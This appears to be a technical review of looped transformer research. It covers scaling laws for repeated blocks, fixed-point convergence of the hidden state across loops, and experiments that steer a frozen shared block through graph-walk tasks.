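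A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. Schwethelm and colleagues extended a standard one to cover loops:

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters that the model uses once, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number in the shared block, $r$ is the number of loops and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The exponent $\varphi$ measures how closely looping a block matches adding different blocks. A block that runs four times lowers the loss as much as four different blocks if $\varphi = 1$, but only as much as one block if $\varphi = 0$.

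The best fit was $\varphi = 0.46$, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. A block that runs four times is worth $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ different blocks, hence the summary "half a block per loop". Each further loop adds less. By the same formula, the second pass adds about 0.38 of a block and the fourth about 0.23, and eight passes are worth only 2.6 blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops performed like an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

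The best evidence against exact repetition in general language modelling comes from comparing models with equal depth, width and training text. Letting the layers differ lowered the loss, and the advantage grew with the number of loops that the different layers replaced. The advantage also persisted at larger scale. A pair of models trained with about 20 times the compute of the largest runs in the main sweep differed in loss by 0.061 nats, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 for the smaller four-loop models.

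But $\varphi$ also depends on how the looped model is trained and wired, so it can't be a pure measure of how different a stack's layers need to be. When Schwethelm and colleagues stopped the backward pass halfway through the loops, as Parcae does, $\varphi$ fell to 0.38. When they carried the state between loops in two parallel streams that the model could mix, $\varphi$ rose to 0.65, and some two-loop models matched or beat the ordinary model. The ordinary model did not receive the same improvement, so that comparison somewhat favored looping.

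Hegazy and colleagues got a more favourable result with their gated model, which uses about the same compute as an ordinary model but stores only 36–37% as many parameters. At the smallest of three sizes, its average loss over three training runs was 3.145, against 3.188 for the ordinary model, although the ordinary runs varied widely and the best reached 3.154. At the two larger sizes, the ordinary models had lower losses, by 0.05 and 0.06 nats. Doubling the training text put the gated model ahead at the middle size and narrowed the gap at the largest.

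### When loops win at equal compute

Looping can also be an alternative to training on more text. Sukthanker and Cameron's small model had been trained on only about 13 tokens per parameter, and extra text helped it more than a loop did. *How to Loop Your Transformer* compared ordinary models trained on 160 tokens per parameter with two-loop models trained on 80, at sizes from 100 million to a billion parameters. The looped models reached a given quality with less training compute. When a model of fixed size has already been trained on a great deal of text, a second pass seems to be a better use of extra compute than more text.

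Prairie and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their scaling laws for Parcae. They fixed the number of parameters and varied how training compute was divided between loops and text. As total compute grew, the best division increased both loops and text, each following a power law. At 1.3 billion parameters, Parcae scored 2.99 points higher than an ordinary model with the same parameters and data on a collection of benchmarks called Core. It reached at most 87.5% of the quality of an ordinary model twice its size. These laws are useful when memory is limited, but because they hold the number of parameters fixed, they don't show whether new layers would have been better than repeated ones.

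*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for looping at scale. Its Loopie models run each layer twice before moving to the next. They are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer stores many small networks and uses only a few for any one token. The larger Loopie has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion per token. The paper compares it with an unlooped model that has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion per token. Loopie performed worse at first, but became better after about 600 billion training tokens and remained better until the comparison ended at 800 billion.

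Gao and colleagues call this comparison compute-matched, but they matched the time per training step. Storing half as many layers left enough memory to process twice as many sequences at once on each device, which made the hardware more efficient. They used this gain to train a larger model. Loopie has 27 layers of width 2,304 and applies each one twice, for 54 layer applications per token, while the comparison model has 48 layers of width 2,048. They estimate that Loopie does about 1.42 times as much arithmetic. Matching by time is reasonable for a company with a fixed number of processors, but it makes the comparison hard to use for testing whether layers repeat, because Loopie was wider, deeper when unrolled and used more computation.

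Gao and colleagues stopped at two loops because the benefit of another loop was largest at two when they compared models that ran each layer $N$ times with models that had $N$ times as many layers. These diminishing returns agree with the exponent below one that Schwethelm and colleagues measured. *How to Loop Your Transformer* also found diminishing returns in models with up to 32 loops. Quality generally improved up to 16 loops, by less each time, and eventually got worse or training became unstable.

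### Repeating one layer, several layers or all of them

If neighbouring layers do nearly the same thing, running each layer several times before moving to the next should work well. If a network cycles through a sequence of different operations, repeating the whole sequence should work better. Results so far conflict on which method is better.

*How to Loop Your Transformer* found that repeating the full stack usually gave the best quality for a fixed number of parameters, while repeating only a middle block improved quality more per unit of compute when compute was scarce. In Loopie's smaller version, running each layer twice in place was slightly worse than repeating the whole stack until about 1.2 trillion training tokens, and better afterwards. The largest training run in *How to Loop Your Transformer* used 155 billion tokens, too few to show a reversal that late. The paper's models also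 had no mixture of experts.

Marques, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing*, divided the middle layers into groups of neighbours and ran each group several times before going on to the next. At an unrolled depth equal to or slightly below the ordinary model's, this gave a lower loss than repeating single layers or the whole middle. The result suggests that layers fall into regions, with more similarity within a region than between regions.

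Their largest model averaged 41.63% on five benchmarks with 805 million stored parameters, and the ordinary model averaged 41.68% with 1.61 billion, excluding the embedding table in both cases. This near-tie is weak evidence, because neither model had learned much of what the benchmarks measure. Both scored about 26% on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and about 51% on WinoGrande, where guessing scores 50%.

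### Almost the same weights

Letting the loops differ slightly tests how much of a stack's advantage depends on large differences between layers. *How to Loop Your Transformer* gave each loop its own adapters, which are small low-rank corrections to the shared weights. The adapters made little difference with two loops but a clear difference with four or eight. In 300-million-parameter models, they added 1.1–4.3% to the parameters outside the embedding table, whereas doubling the number of layers added 51.4%. The model with twice the layers still performed better at comparable compute, so the adapters recovered only part of the benefit of having different layers.

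Saunshi and colleagues studied the same question in an ordinary 24-layer model by adding a loss term that pulled the weights of each four-layer block towards those of the next. After training, the weights of successive blocks had a cosine similarity of about 0.98 or higher. Perplexity was almost unchanged, at 7.38 compared with 7.40 without the extra term, while scores rose from 29.3% to 36.4% on maths and from 47.5% to 57.2% on the reasoning primitives.

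A stack of near-copies did as well as a stack of unconstrained layers, which is a notable result for repeated operation. But two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 still differ by about a fifth of that length, and such differences can build up over six blocks. A strictly looped model of the same shape had a perplexity of 8.79, so the differences between the near-copies mattered a great deal.

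An image model called reViT shows where such differences may be needed. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, repeat a single layer throughout the network. Its attention weights are identical on every pass. Its feed-forward network, the part that works on each token separately, is a mixture of four stored sets of weights:

$$\bar\theta_t = \sum_{e=1}^{4} g_{t,e}\,\theta_e$$

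Each $\theta_e$ is a complete set of feed-forward weights, and $g_{t,e}$ is its share of the mix at pass $t$. The shares add up to one and depend only on how far through the network the pass is. The model mixes the weights before using them, so each pass takes about as much compute as an ordinary layer.

Bulat and colleagues trained reViT on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, alongside ordinary image transformers of the same unrolled depth. They also trained a version of Jacobs and colleagues' phased design, with four distinct repeated blocks.

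| Size | Unrolled depth | Ordinary | Four repeated blocks | reViT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small | 12 | 79.9% (22.1M) | 78.0% (7.9M) | 78.2% (6.1M) |
| Base | 12 | 82.8% (86.6M) | 82.8% (29.9M) | 83.0% (23.6M) |
| Large | 24 | 84.1% (304.4M) | 83.7% (52.4M) | 83.8% (40.9M) |

The figures in brackets are parameters in millions. At the base size, reViT matched the ordinary model with 73% fewer parameters. Exact repetition did much worse at the small size, where a single layer with one fixed feed-forward network scored 70.6%, more than nine points below the ordinary model. The four-way mixture recovered most of that loss.

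The mixture also stores more weights than the plain loop, but this alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. Several rival designs that stored multiple networks and sent image patches through some of them scored only 67.8–70.6% at the same feed-forward compute. Two others, which mixed whole sets of weights according to the features of the image instead of the depth, scored 77.7% and 77.9%. So the successful designs could all change their effective weights from pass to pass, whether or not they had access to the depth. In image classification, at least, the operation seems to have to change with depth, but it needs far fewer than 12 or 24 independent versions.

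### Do layers store knowledge while loops supply procedure?

The usual explanation for the mixed results is that storing facts requires parameters, whereas multi-step reasoning requires depth. A looped model with fewer parameters should therefore store fewer facts, but it can be as deep as a stack of distinct layers. Frey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that feed-forward layers hold factual associations, which suggests that sharing these layers would reduce the number of facts a model can store.

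The explanation fits the broad pattern in both language-model studies. In Saunshi and colleagues' experiments, looping 12 layers twice closed little more than a third of the gap to the 24-layer model on closed-book questions, but beat that model on maths. Frey and colleagues' looped model also did better on maths but worse on everyday knowledge. The explanation also fits the synthetic tasks, which require almost no stored facts.

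It fits the details less well. Looping four layers six times raised the closed-book score from 1.8% to 6.7% without adding parameters, so recall must depend on computation as well as parameter count. The arrangement of the loops also mattered. Running all 12 layers twice scored 9.3%, while looping only the middle four of 12 layers, to the same unrolled depth, scored 11.0%, close to the 11.2% of the model with twice as many stored layers. The stack of near-copies scored 12.5%, higher than the unconstrained stack, which is hard to explain if knowledge needs layers with very different weights.

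Frey and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by adding storage to their looped model, in the form of banks of learned vectors that each layer could look up. The banks added about 10 million parameters in all. If the explanation were right, they should have improved everyday knowledge and left mathematics much as it was. Frey and colleagues tried three starting settings for the gate that controls access to the banks. Mathematics improved in all three, from 1.687 bits per byte to between 1.616 and 1.662. Accuracy on everyday knowledge rose in only one, from 50.1% to 51.1%, and fell to 47.2% and 48.1% in the others. Bits per byte on the same knowledge questions improved in all three, but only slightly in two. The extra storage therefore helped, but without the selective gain in everyday knowledge that the explanation predicts.

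If facts need distinct weights, the exponent $\varphi$ should be especially low for factual recall. The sharpest conflict with this prediction comes from Schwethelm and colleagues, who fitted a separate $\varphi$ for each kind of task. Their exponents for factual recall and reading comprehension were both higher than the one for general prediction, though still below one. On maths word problems and reasoning primitives, they found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models, even in their larger runs.

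This doesn't refute the earlier findings. Saunshi and colleagues trained their 24-layer model with roughly 70 times the compute of the largest runs in Schwethelm and colleagues' main sweep, and small models may be too weak at maths for a difference to appear. Schwethelm and colleagues also measured the loss on the correct answers, while Saunshi and colleagues counted how many answers were right. Loopie's results also fit the explanation poorly. It overtook its rival on eight benchmarks, including several that depend heavily on general knowledge, such as MMLU and CommonsenseQA, despite having a third fewer parameters. Its extra computation may account for the better scores.

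Saunshi and colleagues plotted each model's scores against its perplexity during training. On closed-book questions, looped and ordinary models followed the same line, so the looped models recalled about as many facts as their perplexity would predict. On open-book questions and maths, the looped models scored higher than ordinary models with the same perplexity. Looping therefore seems to reduce a model's general predictive ability, and its recall as a result, but to favour methods that combine information already in the prompt. Why it favours them is still unknown.

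## Does the state settle as the loop repeats?

Each loop usually improves a looped model less than the one before, possibly because the state is approaching a fixed point, a state that the shared block maps to itself, so later loops change it little. In most looped language models that researchers have tested, nearly every token's state settles this way. In Ouro-1.4B it doesn't, although the four loops improve that model a good deal.

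### Fixed points and the spectral radius

Take the rule $x \leftarrow 0.5x + 1$. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on towards 2. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, again heading towards 2. The number 2 is the fixed point, because $0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 2$, and each step halves the distance to it:

$$x_{r+1} - 2 = 0.5\,(x_r - 2)$$

A contraction is a rule that multiplies the distance between any two values by at most some fixed factor below one. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeating the rule from any starting value leads toward that point. The rule $x \leftarrow x + 1$ has no fixed point, so $x$ never settles, and two values that start three apart stay three apart.

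A contraction converges to the same point from every starting state, so if the question entered only through the starting state, every question would get the same answer. With input injection, the rule becomes $x \leftarrow 0.5x + y$, where $y$ is the input, and $x$ settles at $2y$ whatever its starting value. A model without injection, such as Ouro, could still settle on different answers to different questions if its block had many fixed points and the question determined which one the state approached.

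With vectors, a matrix $A$ takes the place of the multiplier 0.5:

$$h^{(r+1)} = Ah^{(r)} + b, \qquad h^{(r)} - h^{*} = A^{r}\,(h^{(0)} - h^{*})$$

An eigenvector of $A$ is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The spectral radius, $\rho(A)$, is the size of the largest eigenvalue. If $\rho(A) < 1$, the state settles from any starting point, and the slowest direction determines how quickly. For example, if the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.2, then after ten loops about 35% of the initial error remains in the first direction and about one ten-millionth in the second. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which make the state rotate. The state spirals inwards if their size is below one and circles forever if their size is exactly one.

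A transformer block is nonlinear, but near a fixed point it can be approximated using its Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes in the incoming state affect the outgoing one. If the Jacobian's spectral radius is below one, the state returns to the fixed point after a small disturbance. This condition doesn't determine what happens further from the fixed point.

### Solving for the fixed point

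If the fixed point is all a model needs, it can solve for that point directly. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, built language models that look for the state $z^{*}$ satisfying

$$z^{*} = f(z^{*}; x)$$

where $x$ is the input and $f$ is a transformer block or another kind of layer. The model uses a standard root-finding procedure, Broyden's method. From its earlier guesses, the solver estimates how the gap $f(z;x) - z$ changes with $z$, then moves to where the gap should be zero.

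Training needs only the solution, because calculus gives the gradient from the fixed-point equation itself:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z^{*}}\,(I - J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights and $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $z^{*}$. The model doesn't have to store intermediate states, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of solver steps.

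Bai and colleagues compared small models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The equilibrium transformer reached a perplexity of 32.4, compared with 34.9 for a transformer that applied one set of weights 16 times and 35.8 for an ordinary four-layer transformer. A larger equilibrium model slightly outperformed an 18-layer transformer, with a perplexity of 23.2 compared with 23.6, and used 3.7 gigabytes of training memory instead of 9.0. But equilibrium models took about 2.8 times as long to train.

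The study also showed that a loop can have a fixed point and fail to reach it. After 12 passes through the training data, the transformer with shared weights tended to oscillate around its fixed point, while the solver still converged. For a simple example, the rule $x \leftarrow -1.5x + 5$ has a fixed point at 2, but starting from 3 it gives 0.5, then 4.25, and each value is further from 2 than the last. The solver needed more steps as training went on, so training didn't make the fixed points easier to find.

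In *Solve the Loop*, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) placed a solver after an ordinary transformer. In their attractor models, the transformer proposes an output vector for each token, and a second, usually smaller network refines the proposal until it nearly stops changing. The proposals moved closer to the fixed point during training, and by the end they could remove the solver with little loss of quality. An ordinary stack can therefore learn to reach, in a single pass, roughly the state at which a loop would settle. Its layers needn't reproduce the steps of that loop, because the training doesn't tie them to those steps.

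### Which language models settle

Blayney and Arroyo ran four models for 128 loops on 256 grade-school maths problems. The models were Huginn, Parcae with 770 million parameters, Ouro-1.4B, and a retrofitted Llama, which is an ordinary Llama model that other researchers had converted into a loop and trained further. For each layer $\ell$ in the shared block, they measured how far its state after loop $r$ was from its state after the last loop:

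$$\lVert h_\ell^{(r)} - h_\ell^{(128)} \rVert$$

In Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, the distance between the current state and the state at loop 128 fell rapidly and stayed low. In Ouro the state kept drifting. The distance has to reach zero at loop 128 in every model, because the state is then compared with itself, so the evidence for settling is how early the distance falls.

Step length is a less reliable guide to whether the state has settled. Ouro's steps also became small, yet its state reached no fixed point. This is possible because shrinking steps can still add up to an unlimited distance. If step $r$ has length $1/r$ and all the steps point the same way, the state travels about 5.4 units in the first 128 steps and another 0.7 in the next 128, and it never stops.

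*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) used step lengths to compare more models. It counted a token as settled if its late steps were less than a quarter as long as its early ones. The ranges below cover different sets of prompts.

| Model | Input injection | Loops run | Tokens that settled |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Huginn | Yes | 16 | 98–100% |
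| Retrofitted OLMo | Yes | 16 | 98–100% |
| Parcae-1.3B | Yes | 8 | 98–100% |
| Ouro-2.6B | No | 6 | 93–96% |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | No | 6 | 40–62% |
| Ouro-1.4B | No | 6 | 10–19% |

The figures for Ouro-1.4B agree with the drift that Blayney and Arroyo found. Ouro-2.6B has the same design with twice as many layers, and it passes the test for most tokens, so the lack of input injection doesn't explain the drift by itself. Further training on reasoning also moved the smaller model towards settling. But a state whose steps shrink like $1/r$ would eventually pass this test too, and six loops are too few to distinguish it from a state that converges.

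A settled state can still change from layer to layer. The rule $0.5x + 1$ can be split into two layers, one that halves its input and one that adds one. At the fixed point, the first layer takes 2 to 1 and the second takes it back to 2 on every loop. Each position in the loop has its own fixed point, and the state moves between them. This is true for a block of any length. If running layers 1 to $k$ returns a state to its starting value, then starting from layer 1's output and running layers 2 to $k$ and then layer 1 returns that same output.

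Blayney and Arroyo found these separate fixed points in the trained models that settled. If the block consists only of residual layers, which add their outputs to the stream, the updates around this cycle must sum to zero. Some layers may therefore make large changes that others cancel. Because layers can do very different jobs even when the state converges from loop to loop, this convergence isn't evidence that neighbouring layers repeat one operation.

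Attention patterns settle along with the states. The weights are the same in every loop, so a layer that receives nearly the same state as in the previous loop produces nearly the same attention pattern. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that relative changes in both the state and the attention patterns fell as the loops went on, for Huginn and four sizes of Parcae on 1,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens each.

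### Tokens settle at different times

In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, Logan (2026) measured convergence in a small looped model with 57 million parameters, trained with an average of eight loops. Like Huginn, the model has input injection and starts from a random state. Logan compared the model's predictions after successive loops using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The average KL divergence fell from 0.39 at loop 2 to 0.00054 at loop 8 and 0.0000085 at loop 16, and the change in the state also shrank.

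The median token settled by about loop 6. At loop 7, 33% of tokens were still changing by more than Logan's threshold of 0.001, compared with 10% at loop 8 and 0.1% at loop 16. White space settled first on average, and content words settled last. The loss stopped improving at about eight loops, and at about four in a smaller model trained for an average of four loops. The speed of settling may therefore depend on how many loops the model usually runs in training, but two models are too few to establish this.

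*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) found only a weak correlation (0.14) in Huginn between a token's position and the number of loops it took to settle. Some later tokens settled before earlier ones, even though each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. This can happen if a later token attends little to the earlier tokens that are still changing, or if their remaining changes have little effect on it.

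A model can also settle into an answer slowly, with its state passing through several predictions on the way. In tests by Olszowiec and colleagues, Huginn's most likely next token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per position as the loops went on, far more often than in the other models.

### Orbits and drifts

Geiping and colleagues noticed that the states of some tokens in Huginn didn't simply converge. In a maths question about a three-egg omelette, the state of the token "3" fell into an orbit, circling in several directions of the vector space at once. Other tokens, which the paper calls sliders, had states that drifted steadily in one direction. The same kinds of path appeared from different random starting states, so the starting noise doesn't explain them. Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic, as periodic patterns do in some ordinary transformers, and that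 drifts might let the model count its loops. These are guesses, because the experiment only tracked the states and didn't test what the paths do.

Orbits, drifts and other unsettled behaviour are also rare. Blayney and Arroyo found them in about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens across the whole test set of grade-school maths problems. The share rose to 0.14% with the long introductory prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used, but only to 0.05% with padding of the same length, so the prompt's length wasn't the whole cause. The retrofitted Llama had almost no such tokens.

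These counts depend on the classification rule, whose thresholds Blayney and Arroyo chose by inspecting examples. A token counted as settled if its state had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with its final state in 90% of the loops. That allows an angle of up to about 18 degrees, so a small, persistent orbit would count as a fixed point. The counts are therefore better evidence that large orbits are rare than that nearly all motion stops.

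*Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (Park and Rusch, 2026) tested the effect of oscillations in two looped models that solve puzzles, FPRM and HRM. Near a fixed point, FPRM's state flipped back and forth along one direction, while HRM's spiralled. In each model, the oscillation died away more slowly than the rest of the motion, and it kept other parts of the state moving because the block mixes directions.

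Park and Rusch then removed the oscillating component once, when the state was already near its fixed point. In FPRM, the state settled sooner and the answer stayed the same. But when they suppressed the oscillation continuously, before the answer had stabilised, FPRM performed worse. Oscillation can therefore help a model find an answer and later delay the state from settling.

*Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers* (Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà, 2025) studied a model with several shared blocks instead of one. The model is about the size of the original small GPT-2, with 12 stored layers. Layers 4 and 7 each loop on their own, layers 5 and 6 loop as a pair, and the other layers run once.

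Within each block, the steps shrank rapidly over the first five to ten loops. In later training, each step also turned roughly 50 to 60 degrees from the one before it (a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.65), so the state followed a curved path as it settled. The jumps from one block to the next were much larger than the average step within a block. Pappone and colleagues describe this pattern as two scales, with small refinements inside a block and coarser changes between blocks.

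This arrangement is closer to an ordinary stack than a single loop is, because it contains different weights as well as repeated ones. Its results suggest that new weights move the state further than another pass through the same weights. However, the model adds fresh random noise at the start of each looped block, which may account for part of the jumps. The evidence also comes from only one small model.

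### What makes a loop settle

Blayney and Arroyo separated the effect of design from that of learning by testing 12-layer blocks with random weights. They tried several placements of normalisation, with and without input injection, and averaged the results over five random initialisations. The state settled in most of the designs with input injection and in none of those without it.

One design without injection appeared to settle when measured by cosine similarity, although its state was still moving. It normalised the input to each part of a layer but not the residual stream, so the stream grew without limit. Each update became so small relative to the stream that it hardly changed the state's direction.

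Ouro normalises the output of each attention and feed-forward sublayer before adding it to the residual stream, and this placement prevented the state from settling even with injection. Blayney and Arroyo don't explain the result. One possibility is that each sublayer adds a vector of roughly constant length, so it can't make smaller corrections as the state nears a fixed point. The state would then stop changing only if these vectors cancelled exactly.

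The effect of injection is easier to explain with the carry-over matrix that Prairie and colleagues used in their analysis of Parcae. Without injection, the matrix is the identity and its spectral radius is one. When a learned matrix $W$ combines the state with the input, the carry-over matrix is the half of $W$ that acts on the state. If its entries start as independent random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$ and the state has $D$ dimensions, then for large $D$

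$$\rho(A) \approx \sigma\sqrt{D}$$

Xavier initialisation, a common way to choose starting weights, makes this about 0.82, so the linear part of such a loop already shrinks the state before training.

In trained models, Blayney and Arroyo measured a spectral radius of 0.24 for Huginn, 0.48 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 for a retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 for a retrofitted OLMo-2. A carry-over matrix with a radius of 0.5, acting alone, would remove about 99% of an initial error in seven loops. Huginn's starting weights had a variance of $2/(5D)$, which by the same formula gives an initial radius of about 0.63, so training seems to have weakened its carry-over further.

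These numbers don't describe the whole loop, because they leave out attention and the feed-forward networks. The analysis doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro at all, since both also normalise the residual stream. Even where it does apply, a radius of one needn't prevent settling. Rewrite the first example as

$$x \leftarrow x + (1 - 0.5x)$$

The carry-over factor is now one, but the bracket, which stands in for the transformer layers, pulls $x$ back towards 2. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained layers do the same.

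Blayney and Arroyo trained versions of the 140-million-parameter Parcae in which a single number, $\rho$, replaced the carry-over matrix. They set $\rho$ to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0 and trained each model with random loop counts that averaged eight and never exceeded 16. They then ran the models for up to 128 loops. With $\rho = 1.0$, the state kept growing and predictions got worse beyond the training range. With the lower values, the size of the state and the quality of predictions stayed steady. The layers of the $\rho = 1.0$ model evidently didn't learn to stop the state from growing, despite training with random loop counts.

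Normalisation inside the layers doesn't prevent this growth. In *Simply Stabilizing Looped Transformers via Fully Looped Architecture*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a plain looped model with six layers, each with its own normalisation. With 12 loops, the state kept growing and the training loss got stuck at a high level within the first 2,000 steps. They fixed the problem by changing how each loop's output enters the next loop. Every layer uses the previous loop's output only to choose what to attend to, so the size of that output doesn't pass directly into the residual stream.

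Whether the state settles can depend on training as well as architecture. Logan trained a small model with exactly four loops every time, and its loss rose from 1.97 at four loops to 2.50 at 16. A comparable model trained with random loop counts stayed at 1.88 from loop 8 to loop 16. The fixed-count model's predictions must have kept changing after the fourth loop, where its training did nothing to keep them steady.

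### What settling proves

Untrained networks with input injection can also settle, but their fixed points do not give useful predictions. Training has to produce a fixed point that gives a good prediction for each input, and only the quality of the predictions can show whether it has. In Logan's model, the loss fell while the state settled. This supports gradual improvement in a looped model that settles, but not in ordinary transformers, whose layers never receive their own output again.

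Looping can help a model even if its state doesn't settle. Ouro-1.4B's accuracy on science questions rises over the four loops it was trained to run, but its state still drifts when the loops continue. A model that always stops at loop four needs a good state only at that point. Olszowiec and colleagues describe Ouro's loop as a learned "four-step pipeline", because its predictions of the prompt's next tokens were best at the third or fourth loop and worse by the sixth.

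Blayney and Arroyo acknowledge that it is still unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning. The answer may depend partly on how a model stores its work. Suppose the input fixes the colour of the first token in a row, and on each loop all the other tokens copy the colour of the token to their left. In a row of nine, the colour reaches the last token after eight loops, and further loops change nothing. In the earlier ring example, by contrast, a ninth loop moves past the answer if the state holds only the current node. A looped model that settles could still solve the ring problem by counting its steps and stopping at eight, but it would have to learn to count as well as how to take each step.

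## Does every loop do the same thing?

To stop at the eighth node of a ring, a looped model must act differently on its ninth loop than on its eighth, although the weights are the same. A shared block can act differently on different states, just as the rule "halve an even number, add one to an odd number" takes 6 to 3 by halving and 3 to 4 by adding. Only experiments can show whether a trained block does one job or several.

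In small models that move through a graph, different loops often cover different distances, and training strongly affects how far each loop goes. In several looped language models, each loop goes through a series of different stages, much as an ordinary transformer does once from its first layer to its last.

### One walk, several schedules

*Shared Weights, Selected Computations* tests models on the eight-hop walk from the first section. The models repeat a two-layer block and were trained on ten-node graphs with requests for one to eight hops. The loss covered only the answer after the last loop, so the models could use any schedule that ended on the right node. For an eight-hop request, a model could take one hop in each of eight loops, or take two hops in each of the first four loops and do nothing in the last four.

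Twelve of the models had eight loops and five had six. Models with the same number of loops differed only in their random seeds. The table shows the most common reading's distance from the start after each loop, for five of the models on rings of ten nodes. Positions are counted back from the correct answer at the last loop.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
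| Eight loops, A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Eight loops, B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight loops, C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Eight loops, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Six loops, E | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – | – |

Five of the twelve eight-loop models moved one node per loop, like model A. The five six-loop models couldn't do this, because six single hops don't reach the eighth node. Three of them moved two nodes at a time, and model E slowed down halfway.

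Many of the models also kept the answer once they had reached it, even when they ran for more loops than in training. Training encouraged this, since a task that needs three hops but runs for eight loops has loops left over.

Model D's reading jumped from the first node to the eighth in a single loop. That loop probably didn't step through seven nodes one at a time. The block may have worked out the route in a form that the output layer can't read, for instance by finding the node two ahead of every node, then four ahead, then eight. The readings show what the model would predict after each loop, which is only indirect evidence of what the loop did.

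### Steering a frozen block

Changing the state and watching what the same weights do next is a more direct test. The experimenters let model E finish an eight-hop walk, froze its weights and ran the block a seventh time. The answer moved on by exactly one node in 48.2% of cases. They then trained a linear map $M$ to adjust each token's vector just before the extra loop:

$$h^{(7)} = G(M(h^{(6)}))$$

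With one such map, the extra loop moved one node forward in 99.6% of cases, and with another, trained for two hops, it moved two nodes forward in 98.2%. Neither the model nor the maps had been trained on these graphs.

Only the frozen block can look up an edge, because that requires moving information between tokens and the map acts on each token separately. In a test with two extra loops, each with its own map, the final answer was right in 78.9% of cases. Reading the state after the second map but before the block ran gave the right answer in only 0.7%.

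The experimenters traced the effect to attention. An attention head computes a pattern $\alpha$, which determines how much each token takes from every other token, and values $V$, which are the content taken. Its output is $\alpha V$, so one can copy the pattern from one run into another and keep the second run's values.

Suppose the first run is at node C, which leads to D. The second run is at node A, which leads to B, and in its graph C leads to E. If the attention pattern determines which node the model looks up, copying the pattern from the first run should make the second run look up C in its own graph and output E. The second run output E in 77.8% of cases. Copying the head's whole output instead produced D in 80.9%.

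Swapping attention patterns could also change the number of hops. The experimenters ran the same state through the one-hop and two-hop maps and exchanged the attention patterns of the block's second layer between the two runs. Two-hop patterns raised the share of two-hop answers in the one-hop run from 0.1% to 65.9%, and one-hop patterns raised the share of one-hop answers in the two-hop run from 0.5% to 78.5%. These are averages over three models chosen because their readings already showed both kinds of step, so they may not hold for other models.

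Ouro-2.6B gave a similar result on prompts in ordinary English. Each prompt describes ten people who pass a letter to one another and asks who holds it after a given number of passes. After fine-tuning on one to four passes, the model got none of 256 eight-pass questions right. With a steering map applied before its second, third and fourth loops, it got 251 right. It had only four loops, so it can't have tracked the eight passes at a rate of one per loop.

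Copying the attention patterns of just 16 heads in the fourth loop from the steered run into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers. Copying the values gave none, and using the same heads' patterns from the second loop also gave none. The same heads, with the same weights, evidently attended to different positions in the two loops.

The experimenters could no longer reliably control the graph models when they chained the maps. In model E, applying the one-hop map worked 93.6% of the time on two successive loops, but only 56.3% on three. After eight loops that mixed the two maps, about 10% of answers were right, no better than picking one of the ten nodes at random.

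The three models that had moved two nodes at a time during the original walk also did better when they kept moving two at a time. Applying the two-hop map twice worked in 85–98% of cases, while applying the one-hop map twice worked in only 18–23%. A map could push the state towards either kind of step once, but the resulting state seems to have suited the next loop only if the model had learned to take that kind of step repeatedly.

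### Training sets the pace

If the maps select from operations a block has learned, changing the training should change what they can select. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* tested this with five pairs of eight-loop models. One model in each pair was trained with a loss only on the final answer. The other was trained to output the first node after loop one, the second after loop two, and so on, which is a form of deep supervision.

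When these models ran a ninth loop, those with stepwise training always moved on by one node and those with final-only training always stayed where they were. Steering maps then gave the following results:

| Training | One hop | Two hops |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every loop | 100% | 13.2% |

Stepwise training produced a block that was very good at single hops and hard to shift to any other behavior. A regular trajectory of one step per loop is therefore limited evidence that looping itself encourages a step-by-step algorithm, because the training loss may have required that pattern.

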